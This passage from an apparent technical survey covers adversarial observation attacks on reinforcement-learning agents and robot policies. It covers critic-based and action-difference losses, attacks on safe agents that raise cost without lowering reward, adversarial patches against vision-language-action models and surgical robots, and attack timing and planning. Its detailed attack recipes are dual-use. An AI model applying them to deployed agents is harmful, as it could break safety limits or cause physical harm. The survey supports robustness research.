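The penalty made the attack weaker on the ordinary Humanoid agent and slightly weaker on both Reacher agents. Some of the gains are uncertain. The ordinary DDPG Hopper's return without the penalty has a standard deviation of 1,468, which is larger than its average. The comparison also favours the penalised critic, because Zhang and colleagues could choose the best of several values of λ, while "no penalty" is a single setting. Choosing the best λ is unlikely to explain all of the large differences in PPO Hopper and the pendulum, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

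Robust Sarsa needs less access than an attack through the training critic, because the attacker can train a new critic just by watching the victim's observations, actions and rewards. It still isn't a black-box attack, since the attacker needs the policy's weights to backpropagate the loss to the observation. The attack's ranking against others doesn't show how much the penalty contributes.

### A critic that sets the size of the attack

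In their 2026 study of reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues use one value estimate to choose the direction of a perturbation and another to choose its size. The attacks are meant for training, where an attack that is too strong leaves the agent with nothing to learn from and a weak one doesn't teach it much.

For the direction, they take a single step through the critic and the policy:

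x′ = x − η · g / ‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of q(x, μ(x)) through μ only

Here x is the observation, μ(x) is the mean action of a SAC agent, q is its critic and η is the step length. The code freezes the critic's copy of x, so this is the corrected form. The critic learns from clean observations, although the policy sees perturbed ones.

Dividing by ‖g‖₂ gives every step the length η, even when the gradient is close to zero. SAC rewards randomness as well as return, so its average action may differ from the one the critic rates highest, which may leave some gradient. If it doesn't, small critic errors determine the direction of the step, as in the example with the best action at 0.11.

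The size of the perturbation depends on how much reward the agent should still be able to obtain. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve the worst-case value plus a share α of the gap between that value and the value under normal conditions. For example, if an action is worth 100 normally and 20 under the strongest allowed attack, α = 0.6 means the agent must still be able to achieve 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. On the narrow bridge described earlier, only a small perturbation meets this condition, but on open ground a large one may also meet it.

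Computing this exactly would require the best possible policy for every attack. Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the agent and train a network to predict its return for each state and perturbation size. At each time step, they test 40 sizes, starting at 0.3 and shrinking by a quarter each time, and find the largest size η* that preserves enough predicted return. They then draw the actual size from an exponential distribution that exceeds η* only 1% of the time. Its average is about 0.22 η*, so most perturbations are much smaller than the condition allows.

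They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With the agent's weights fixed, lowering α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then trained agents under attack for 30 million steps, with three random seeds per setting. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 were robust to a wide range of perturbation sizes, and 0.6 did best. Agents trained with one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly at that size. Agents trained with sizes drawn uniformly at random were robust over a wider range, but had lower returns than the agent trained with α = 0.6.

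Adjusting the size therefore seems to help training, at least on this robot. The evidence of robustness is more limited, because the tests use only single-step attacks. One uses the gradient through the critic, one uses the gradient through the policy's output, and one moves in a random direction. An agent could learn to resist all three and still fail against PGD with the same critic loss.

### Raising cost, or reward, in safe agents

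In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward for progress on the task and a separate cost for violating a safety constraint, such as a speed limit. The agent should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost at or below a threshold κ. An attacker can then use two critics, Q_r for reward and Q_c for cost.

Liu and colleagues proposed two attacks on such agents. The maximum-cost attack searches for an observation that raises the average of Q_c(s, a) over the actions the victim might take. The maximum-reward attack does the same with Q_r(s, a). Both attacks evaluate the critic at the true state. PPO-based victims have neither Q_c nor Q_r, so these critics must be trained separately.

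An attack that raises the victim's reward can make the victim unsafe. The best safe policy has the highest expected return of all policies that respect the threshold, so any policy with a higher return must break the threshold. The perturbed victim amounts to a new policy, and it is unsafe if the attack lifts its expected return above that of the best safe policy.

Suppose the action a is a speed, the estimated reward is Q_r = 4a, the estimated cost is Q_c = a², and the cost may not exceed 4. The best safe speed is 2, with a reward of 8. An attack that raises the speed to 2.5 increases the reward to 10 and the cost to 6.25, which exceeds the limit.

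The example also shows why the two attacks may start in the same direction. A common training method maximises Q_r − λQ_c, where λ here is the weight on violations. At the best action the slope of this expression is zero, so the slope of Q_r equals λ times the slope of Q_c. In the example, both slopes are 4 at a speed of 2, so λ is 1. Whenever λ is positive and training has converged, the gradients of both critics give the same direction for the first step. The slopes need not be zero, so FGSM has a direction to follow, which it may not have against an ordinary agent.

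The argument assumes an optimal victim, but real victims are not optimal. A cautious agent that drives at 1.5 could speed up to 2 and earn more without exceeding the threshold. The proof also covers only the return over whole episodes, while the attack raises Q_r one step at a time, on the assumption that the victim acts normally afterwards.

Liu and colleagues attacked agents in two tasks. In Run, a robot earns reward for moving fast but must obey a speed limit and stay between two boundaries. In Circle, it earns reward for circling on a path that lies partly outside the safe region. The budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged "ant". Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost:

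| Task | No attack | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone, Run | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant, Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car, Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

In three of the six tasks, the maximum-reward attack caused clearly more cost than the attack that targeted cost directly. In the car and drone Run tasks, the two attacks caused equal cost, and cost varied so little between episodes that both had probably reached a ceiling. In four tasks the reward rose, so an operator who monitored only reward would have noticed nothing wrong.

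The results on the two remaining tasks are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the drone's Circle task, the "maximum-reward" attack cut the reward by 83%. An inaccurate critic could explain this. Another possible explanation is that the attack considers only one step at a time, so it may gain a little reward now and lose control of the drone later. If the drone crashed early, it would also have had less time to accumulate cost, which is the measurement problem that Fan and colleagues describe.

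Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the extra cost from perturbing a single time step:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε · C · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, C is the largest cost per step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next. The paper presents the p term as a reason for agents to stay away from unsafe states. With γ = 0.99, however, the other term is 99 while p is at most 1, so the limit depends mainly on the budget and the smoothness of the policy, and barely on the agent's distance from unsafe states.

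Smoothing the policy was not enough to protect the agent in their experiments. With Zhang and colleagues' regulariser, which limits changes in the policy's output, the car in Circle had a cost of 126 under the maximum-cost attack, more than three times the ordinary agent's. Training directly on maximum-cost attacks reduced the cost to 1.4 but also lowered the reward without an attack from 447 to 270.

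*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) applied both attacks to teams of agents in which the attacker can perturb only some members' observations. Which attack was stronger depended on the task. When the team controlled a running robot that had to avoid moving obstacles, the attack using the reward critic caused more violations. In another task, the team turned objects with two robot hands, and a violation occurred when one finger moved too far. The maximum-cost attack did more harm in 10 of 12 comparisons on that task. Running faster probably brings the robot closer to obstacles, whereas turning an object well need not involve the restricted finger.

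In one hand-control result, the maximum-reward attack on a single agent raised the team's reward from 619 to 636, and its cost stayed at zero. The standard deviation was 47, so the gain may be noise. If it is real, the team had been cautious and could have earned more reward within its limits.

Teammates can also compensate for a misled agent. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed an attack that first uses the critic to choose harmful actions for the misled agents, assuming the other agents respond as helpfully as they can within a set range. It then searches for observations that produce those actions. When three agents on the same team were attacked, the cost-based version raised the cost to 21.4, compared with 18.6 for the maximum-cost attack. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 5.57, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

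Larger budgets did not always cause more violations. In one type of team, when two or three agents were attacked, the new attacks were strongest at a budget of about 0.06 and weaker above it. A perfect search would do at least as well on its loss with a larger budget, so either the search missed the best perturbations, or raising the critic's estimate at each step did not raise the total cost over the episode.

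## Losses that maximise the change in the policy's output

An attacker who has the policy but no reliable critic can still measure how much a perturbation changes the policy's output. Zhang and colleagues use this measure in their maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which needs only the policy's weights and the current observation.

### The MAD attack

For a true state s, MAD searches within the budget for the observation ŝ that maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the victim's clean and perturbed action distributions:

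L(ŝ) = KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ))

When the policy chooses from a list of actions, the KL divergence is the sum over those actions of p ln(p/q), where p is an action's probability on the clean observation and q is its probability on the perturbed one. The sum is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues designed MAD for continuous actions. For a Gaussian policy with the same spread in every state, the divergence is

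L(ŝ) = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where μ is the mean action and the covariance matrix Σ describes the spread. If the joints of a robot vary independently, this is half the sum of the squared changes in the mean action, with each change measured in that joint's standard deviations. Suppose one joint has a standard deviation of 0.1 and moves by 0.2, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and moves by 1. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a total of 2.5. MAD therefore favours joints where the victim's actions normally vary little. A DDPG policy has no spread, so the attack maximises the squared distance between the two action vectors.

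The loss also works on a softmax policy. In the three-action example with ε = 0.25, FGSM with the untargeted loss reached the corner where the victim takes B, which has a divergence of 0.14. The corner where the victim takes C has a divergence of 0.40, the highest of the four corners, so a perfect MAD search would find it and the victim would lose 2.0. The divergence is highest there because C takes probability from both A and B; the loss doesn't measure how bad C is.

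Zhang and colleagues also combine MAD with their Robust Sarsa critic by minimising αQ(s, π(ŝ)) − (1 − α)KL. They write that α is usually close to 1 because Q-values can be much larger than the divergence. But in their formula, balancing the two terms when Q-values are larger would need an α close to 0, so anyone who reimplements the attack should try the whole range of α.

### What the bound supports

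The motivation for MAD is an upper limit on the harm that a perfect attacker can do. In any state,

loss of expected return ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

R is the largest absolute value of the reward. D is the largest total variation distance between the clean and perturbed action distributions, over all states and allowed perturbations. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and lies between 0 and 1. The proof treats the victim under attack as a second policy and applies a known bound on the difference between two policies' returns. Since D is hard to compute for most distributions, Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence, using D ≤ √(KL/2).

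With γ = 0.99, the constant in front of D is 19,802R. But discounted returns lie between −100R and 100R, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200R, and the bound is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.01. For a Gaussian policy with one action, D reaches 0.01 when the mean moves by 2.5% of a standard deviation. A move of one full standard deviation gives D = 0.38 and a bound of about 7,600R, which is 38 times the largest possible reduction. With a shorter horizon of γ = 0.9, the bound is informative up to a D of about 0.11.

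The perturbation that changes the policy's output most may not do the most harm, even if the upper bound is tight. Suppose one perturbation moves a walking robot's wrist torque by three standard deviations and the robot stays upright, while another moves its ankle torque by one standard deviation and the robot falls. The divergences are 4.5 and 0.5, so MAD selects the first perturbation.

The bound is a better argument for a defence than for an attack, because a policy whose output barely changes can't lose much return. Zhang and colleagues train their regularised agents to keep this same divergence small, so testing them with MAD measures the quantity they were trained on. One such Hopper agent kept 93% of its return under MAD but only a third under Robust Sarsa.

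### Zero gradient at the clean observation

For the Gaussian policy, the gradient of the MAD loss is

∇L = JᵀΣ⁻¹(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where J contains the slopes of the mean action with respect to the observation. At ŝ = s the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero too. Unlike the critic loss, the action-difference loss always has this problem, because the divergence is at its minimum when the observation is unchanged. Plain FGSM therefore returns the clean observation, and PGD from a zero perturbation never moves.

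Suppose a policy has the mean action μ(s) = 2s + s², the true state is 0 and the perturbation budget is 0.5. The clean action is 0, so a perturbation δ gives a squared change in the action of (2δ + δ²)².

| Start | Slope at the start | PGD ends at | Action | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.56 |

An attack that starts just above zero reaches nearly three times the squared change of one that starts just below zero. The attacker can't tell from the slopes near zero which side is better, because the policy is almost linear there and opposite perturbations change the action by almost the same amount. With one random start, the chance of reaching the higher peak is 50%, and with five it is 97%.

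Zhang and colleagues add Langevin noise to the gradient to start the search. Under a maximum-norm budget, their algorithm takes the sign of this sum, so the first step moves every input up or down at random.

Another remedy is to give the attack a target action. In their 2026 study of reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues attack a SAC agent by drawing a random action near the agent's own and taking one step that brings the agent's output closer to it. In the example above, a target above 0 leads to δ = 0.5 and a target below 0 leads to δ = −0.5, so a single step is enough, but its direction still depends on the random target.

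*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran into the same zero gradient when changing a robot policy's weights instead of its observations, and avoided it by pushing the action along a fixed direction u. An observation attacker could do the same, since the gradient Jᵀu is usually not zero at the clean observation. In the example, the attacker would find the better side by taking one FGSM step for u and one for −u, then keeping whichever changes the action more.

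### DAPGD and the cost of sampling

Duan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, proposed distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD). It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as the overlap between two distributions shrinks:

L(ŝ) = −ln ∫ √(π(a | ŝ) π(a | s)) da

The search starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which avoids the zero gradient. It then takes 50 or 100 sign steps of 2/255 within a budget of 0.1. (The printed algorithm adds the clipped perturbation to the perturbed observation instead of the clean one. Taken literally, this would exceed the budget about fiftyfold after 50 steps, so it is presumably a misprint.)

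The victims were TRPO agents, trained by reinforcement to drive a simulated car to a goal, around a circle or to a series of buttons. The average returns over 1,000 episodes in three experiments included:

| Attack | Steps | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 50 | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| PGD | 100 | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
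| EOTPGD | 50 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 7.1 |
| TPGD | 50 | 20.3 | 33.9 | 6.5 |
| DAPGD | 50 | 20.1 | 33.4 | 5.9 |
| DAPGD | 100 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 5.4 |

PGD with 50 steps did less damage than a single FGSM step in all three tasks. The reason is probably the loss. At each step, this version of PGD draws one action from the clean distribution and one from the perturbed distribution, and increases the squared difference between them. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, that difference is

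μ(ŝ) − μ(s) + σ(ξ′ − ξ)

where ξ and ξ′ are the random parts of the two draws. Early in the search, the policy's mean has hardly moved, so chance decides most of the steps. Fifty random steps of 2/255 typically leave an input about 0.055 from where it started, and 100 steps leave it about 0.078 away. FGSM moves every input by the full 0.1. This fits the table, where PGD needs 100 steps to match FGSM. It also explains why FGSM did any damage at all, since two random actions differ even when the observations are identical.

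EOTPGD reduces this noise by averaging gradients. It did more damage than 50-step PGD in every task, though only slightly more in Circle. TPGD comes from TRADES, a training method for robust image classifiers, and maximises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs. It came close to DAPGD in Goal and Circle.

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced the return by 18.67% more than the best other attack. This figure is an average of 6.5% in Goal, 4.8% in Circle and 45% in Button, so most of the advantage comes from Button. Returns are also smallest in Button, and the standard deviations there (0.3 for DAPGD and 0.8 for TPGD) are large relative to the gap between the two attacks.

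They repeated the test on agents that had trained for a further five million steps under 50-step PGD, and reported an average advantage of 25.38%. Getting this number requires measuring each drop from the return under 50-step PGD instead of the return without an attack, which makes small differences look large. In Circle, for example, DAPGD reduced the return to 37.9 and the best other attack to 38.0.

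### Two distances, one attack

For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the integral in the Bhattacharyya distance has an exact solution. Let d² = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ(ŝ) − μ(s)). Then

KL divergence = d²/2 and Bhattacharyya distance = d²/8

One loss is always four times the other, so their gradients have the same signs. Sign-based PGD produces the same perturbation from either loss if the starting point and step size are the same. DAPGD therefore differs from MAD only in how it starts the search.

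In Button, however, Duan and colleagues found that the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) and the Wasserstein distance each did less damage than the Bhattacharyya distance at every number of steps. With a fixed covariance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence also depends only on d and rises with it, so it should give the same sign steps. Only the Wasserstein distance could differ, because it doesn't divide the changes by the policy's spread.

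One possible explanation is that the spread of these policies varied with the observation. If a perturbation leaves the mean unchanged and halves a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence that MAD uses is 0.81. If it doubles the standard deviation, the divergence is 0.32. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.11 in both cases. A KL attack may therefore use more of its perturbation budget to make the victim's actions less random, which can be harmless or even help the victim.

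Differences in the code could also be responsible, for instance if some of the distances were estimated from samples. Chance may explain part of the gap in Button but is a less likely explanation in Circle, where DAPGD and TPGD differed by 0.3 to 0.5 and the standard deviations were below 0.1. The experiments give good support for comparing whole distributions, as TPGD also does, instead of sampled actions, but much weaker support for using the Bhattacharyya distance in particular.

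### Large changes that do little harm

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3 agents, which learn by reinforcement and act on an internal memory of past images. They measured how far each attack moved the agent's action distribution and how much return the agent lost. In a simulated walking task, MAD and DAPGD moved the distribution almost equally far, with average KL divergences of 0.75 and 0.78, but MAD lowered the return by 2% and DAPGD by 19%. In Pong the order reversed, with drops of 67% for MAD and 10% for DAPGD. Each average covers only five episodes, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

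In the walking task, the attack with the largest divergence, 1.35, cut the return by 17%, while Wang and colleagues' own attack cut it by 26% with a divergence of 1.13. Their attack lowers V(ŝ), an objective that failed against two of Zhang and colleagues' three ordinary PPO agents. Here the attack is restricted to 32 directions that the attacker computes in advance from the critic's gradients. Without that restriction, it cut the return by only 13%.

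A perturbed image may also alter the victim's memory and so affect a later decision, even if the current action stays the same. A loss that compares only the current actions does not measure this effect.

Zhu and colleagues use MAD as a baseline attack on safe multi-agent systems. They note that it can strongly disturb the agents' actions but does not specifically raise safety costs or preserve reward.

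### Surgical robots

The action-difference loss doesn't require a reward, so an attacker can also use it on policies that learned by imitating demonstrations. These policies usually have no critic, so the attacker would have to train one to use the worst-action or critic losses.

Jin and colleagues applied it to three kinds of imitation policy on a surgical robot. ACT predicts a short sequence of actions. Diffusion Policy generates actions by removing noise from random numbers step by step. π0, a large vision-language-action (VLA) model, outputs robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. A human operator recorded 80 demonstrations of debridement (here, moving a piece of foam from a soft phantom to a container) and 100 of suturing.

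To disrupt the task, the attacker maximises ‖a′ − a‖², where a is the clean action and a′ the action under attack. To steer the robot, the attacker minimises ‖a′ − (a + b)‖², where b is a chosen offset for each joint. The steering loss generally has a gradient at the clean image, but the disruption loss doesn't, so PGD needs a nonzero start unless the policy's own randomness makes a′ and a differ. The numbers of successful trials out of ten under disruption were:

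| Task | Policy | No attack | Random noise | Fixed perturbation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement | ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Debridement | Diffusion Policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Debridement | π0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing | ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Suturing | Diffusion Policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Suturing | π0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the damage came from the computed pattern. ACT and π0 tended to fail by making sudden, oversized movements. Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly, but small errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle badly.

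Steering the robot worked much less well, although it also made most trials fail. In debridement, PGD shifted the target joint by 0.8% of its normal action for ACT, −1.1% for Diffusion Policy and −0.6% for π0, where a negative number means the wrong direction. The trained attack network described earlier shifted it by 1.9% to 4.6% in debridement but at most 0.7% in suturing. An attack that reduces the success rate to zero therefore does not necessarily give the attacker control of the robot.

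They tested two defences, using ACT on debridement with ten trials per condition. JPEG compression raised the success rate from 60% to 80% under the fixed perturbation and from 0% to 30% under PGD, but did not raise it against the trained network. Adversarial training based on TRADES penalised changes in the action under attack. The resulting policy succeeded in 30% of trials with no attack, down from 90%, and in 20% under PGD. Penalising output changes protects a policy only if it can still respond to changes that matter, such as the position of the foam.

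### Vision-language-action models

Attackers of large robot policies often use a patch, a small printed pattern in the camera's view, instead of changing every pixel. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) introduced UADA, which optimises a patch to make the policy's actions differ more from the intended ones. The paper mainly attacks OpenVLA, which learned from demonstrations and outputs its actions as tokens, like words.

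UADA is much weaker against π0, which produces actions by flow matching. The model starts from random noise and moves it towards a sensible action in ten small steps, computing a new velocity, or direction of movement, at each step. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) maximises the squared difference between the velocities for the clean and patched images at the first step only. The attack optimises one patch with 500 PGD steps over 696 camera images and then uses it unchanged. The patch starts as a grey square over the gripper, because the gradient of this loss is zero at the clean image.

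They tested versions of π0 and its successor π0.5 that had learned from demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. "Tasks broken" is the relative fall in the success rate, and "action change" is the average change as a share of the largest possible one:

| Patch | Loss compares | π0: tasks broken | π0: action change | π0.5: tasks broken | π0.5: action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
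| Random | – | 3.7% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| UADA | Final actions | 13.2% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| EDPA | Image features | 25.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | First velocities | 99.8% | 8.5% | 99.3% | 20.0% |

For π0, the patches covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image, except EDPA's, which needed four times the area. All patches for π0.5 were the larger size. UADA's results on π0.5 varied greatly between three random seeds, so some of its weakness may come from the search for a patch.

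Patches that changed the actions more also caused more tasks to fail, but an average change of 8.5% was enough to make nearly all of them fail. In the five π0 episodes that Tae and Lee examined, the robot closed its gripper after about four control steps with the patch, long before it reached the object, and after about 46 steps without it. A badly timed error in one component of the action can ruin an episode without a large average change.

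Attacking more of the velocities made the patch less effective. The average share of tasks it broke fell from 99.8% with the first step alone to 77.5% with the first three and 79.7% with the first five. Tae and Lee trace this to conflicting gradients. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so adding them cancels part of the signal. The result also depends on how far the patch may differ from its grey starting image. It broke at most 8.2% of tasks at a limit of 0.05 and 97% at 0.1.

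Some attacks on imitation policies raise the training loss instead of comparing two outputs. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) does this with one fixed perturbation. For Diffusion Policy, it increases the error in predicting the noise added to an action. For a policy that scores actions by energy, it raises the energy of the demonstrator's action, which makes that action less likely. These losses usually have a nonzero gradient at the clean image, because a trained policy still makes some errors. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) instead disturbs the visual features the model passes to its later layers.

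*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) places an adversarial object in the scene and combines three losses. The first moves the robot off its path, with different weights for different phases of the task. The second rewards the failure of tasks that normally succeed. The third increases the difference in direction between successive actions, which makes the robot oscillate. MAD instead compares clean and perturbed actions at one moment.

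Attackers who want a particular movement use a targeted loss. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) optimises a patch with cross-entropy on the action tokens if the attacker can read the model's scores, and squared error on the decoded actions otherwise. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) attacks diffusion policies, which normally learn from demonstrations, with a loss that rewards movement in a chosen direction. The gradient passes back through the whole denoising process to the patch. The attacker prepares a set of patches in advance and selects among them with a keyboard while the robot is running.

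## Attacks that plan over several time steps

The losses described so far measure a perturbation's effect on the victim's current action. An attacker who can attack again may do more harm overall by doing less now. In the earlier two-state task, for example, forcing the victim to stop early saved it from a bigger loss. Sun and colleagues call attacks that ignore this tradeoff "myopic". To plan ahead, the attacker needs to know how much reward the victim can still earn from each state while the attacks continue.

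### The strongest adversary

Zhang and colleagues define this quantity with a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show in state s, for example everything within ε of the true observation. For a fixed policy π, the lowest expected return that any attacker can force from state s satisfies a Bellman equation:

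V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The policy receives ŝ, but the reward R and the probability p of reaching the next state s′ depend on the true state s. V appears on both sides because the attacks continue after the next step. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state, starting from any guess for V, converges to the solution. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce it to 1% of its initial size.

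In the two-state task, without discounting, V is 0 in state 2 if the attacker can fool the victim there. In state 1, stopping then gives a return of 3 and going on gives 0, so the attacker lets the victim go on. If the budget is too small to fool the victim in state 2, V is 10 there, and the attacker should force the victim to stop in state 1. A worst-action attack forces the stop in both cases.

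The sum over next states is Q̃(s, a), the Q-value of action a when the attacks continue. The attacker therefore minimises the average of Q̃(s, a) over the victim's actions. This is the critic loss with Q̃ in place of the usual critic, which estimates the return when the victim acts normally from the next step on. The attacker cannot measure Q̃ before having an attack, so it has to improve both together.

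Zhang and colleagues also prove that when the victim is frozen and acts only on its current observation, the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process. The attacker's action is the observation it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. By standard theory, a strongest adversary therefore exists and needs neither randomness nor memory. If the victim remembers earlier observations, the attacker has to treat that memory as part of the state.

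### Three states and a grid

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an example that has three states and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, or from S3 back to S1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving out of S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

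The best policy without an attack moves in S1 and stays in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker shows S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when it is S2 or S3. The victim then stays in S1 and moves everywhere else, so it never earns anything. The returns under the strongest attack are:

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
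| Best without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore their observations, so the attacker cannot influence them. No policy is best from every state. Only a policy that always stays can guarantee 100 from S2, and it earns nothing from S1.

The example also shows that ordinary Q-values can greatly understate the damage. In each state, the right action has a Q-value of 100 and the wrong one 99, because the victim would correct its mistake at the next step. A single mistake reduces the return by 1, but making the same mistake at every step reduces it by all 100. A worst-action attack would still choose the right perturbations here, unlike in the two-state task, because the wrong action has the lower Q-value in every state.

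How much planning adds depends on the task. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) computed the strongest attack exactly on a 6 by 6 grid. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners, and the attacker can shift its observed position by one cell. The agent reached a corner from 24 of the 34 other cells under an untargeted attack, 8 under a worst-action attack, and 7 under the strongest attack. On this grid, picking a harmful action mattered far more than planning ahead.

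Neither example involves a neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, make the same point with an agent that has an exactly optimal policy for a grid with traps. The adversary shifts the agent's observed position by one cell, which makes the agent repeatedly walk into a trap. A policy with a memory of eight internal states almost eliminated the effect. Smoother networks alone would not fix such a weakness.

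### Choosing when to attack

The Bellman equation needs a value for every state, which is out of reach for Atari images. Some attackers plan only the timing and leave the choice of perturbation to a per-step loss. An episode of L time steps offers 2^L combinations of steps to attack, too many to try. Lin and colleagues instead measure how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst:

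c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability

The attacker perturbs the input whenever c(s), which measures how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others, reaches a threshold β. For a DQN, the action probabilities come from a softmax over the Q-values at temperature 1. The attack's timing relies on a well-trained agent having strong preferences when its choice matters. In Pong, for instance, a perturbation made the agent miss when the ball was close to the paddle, but had no effect on the score when the ball was far away.

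Lin and colleagues used this rule with the Carlini and Wagner attack to push the victim toward its least-preferred action. Across five Atari games, perturbing an average of 25% of the time steps did as much damage as perturbing all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game except Pong.

The strength of an agent's preference is an imperfect sign of how much a decision matters. If an A3C agent gives two safe actions a probability of 0.5 each and a fatal one 0, c is 0.5. If in another state it gives two equally good actions probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, c is 0.9. With β = 0.8, the attacker would attack only in the second state, even though the choice of action matters only in the first. For a DQN, c also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, c is 0.44, but multiplying all rewards by 10 raises it to 0.88.

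Kos and Song use the victim's value estimate, V(s), instead. They attacked their A3C Pong agent with FGSM at ε = 0.001 only when V(s) was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This took about 120 perturbations per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which took about 125. This rule can also choose the wrong frames. V(s) is high just after a winning shot, when nothing the agent does can change the point, and it may be low just before the agent has to save a point.

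Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. This saves the attacker computing time, but it doesn't make the attack harder to detect because the attack still alters every frame.

Both timing rules use only the victim's clean outputs. A planner would compare the return from attacking now with the return from saving the attack for later. The Bellman equation can make this comparison if the state also includes the number of attacks left.

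### Luring the victim to a chosen state

In Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack", the attacker picks a target state and tries to bring the victim there within H time steps. At each time step, the attack proceeds as follows.

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of H actions.
2. Use a video prediction network to predict the image at the end of each sequence.
3. Keep the 400 sequences whose final images are closest to the target, and sample new sequences that favour the actions in those 400. Repeat this for five rounds.
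4. Take the best sequence and use the Carlini and Wagner attack to make the victim perform its first action.
5. Observe the state that results and plan again from there.

Because the attack plans again at every step, one failed perturbation does not ruin the whole route. The planner needs no information about the victim, and only step 4 uses the victim's network.

Lin and colleagues created targets by taking random actions for H steps from each of ten points in an episode and saving the final state. They then returned to each starting point and attacked. In three of the five games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q*bert), the attack reached more than 70% of targets up to 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

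Every target was reachable by construction, and the victim may end up near some of the closest ones without any attack, so success on more distant targets is more informative. The measure of success is the distance between two images. In Pong, this distance can be small even if the ball, which covers few pixels, is in the wrong place. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent over dozens of steps, but not how often this leads to a state that seriously harms the agent.

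### Learning the attack from reward

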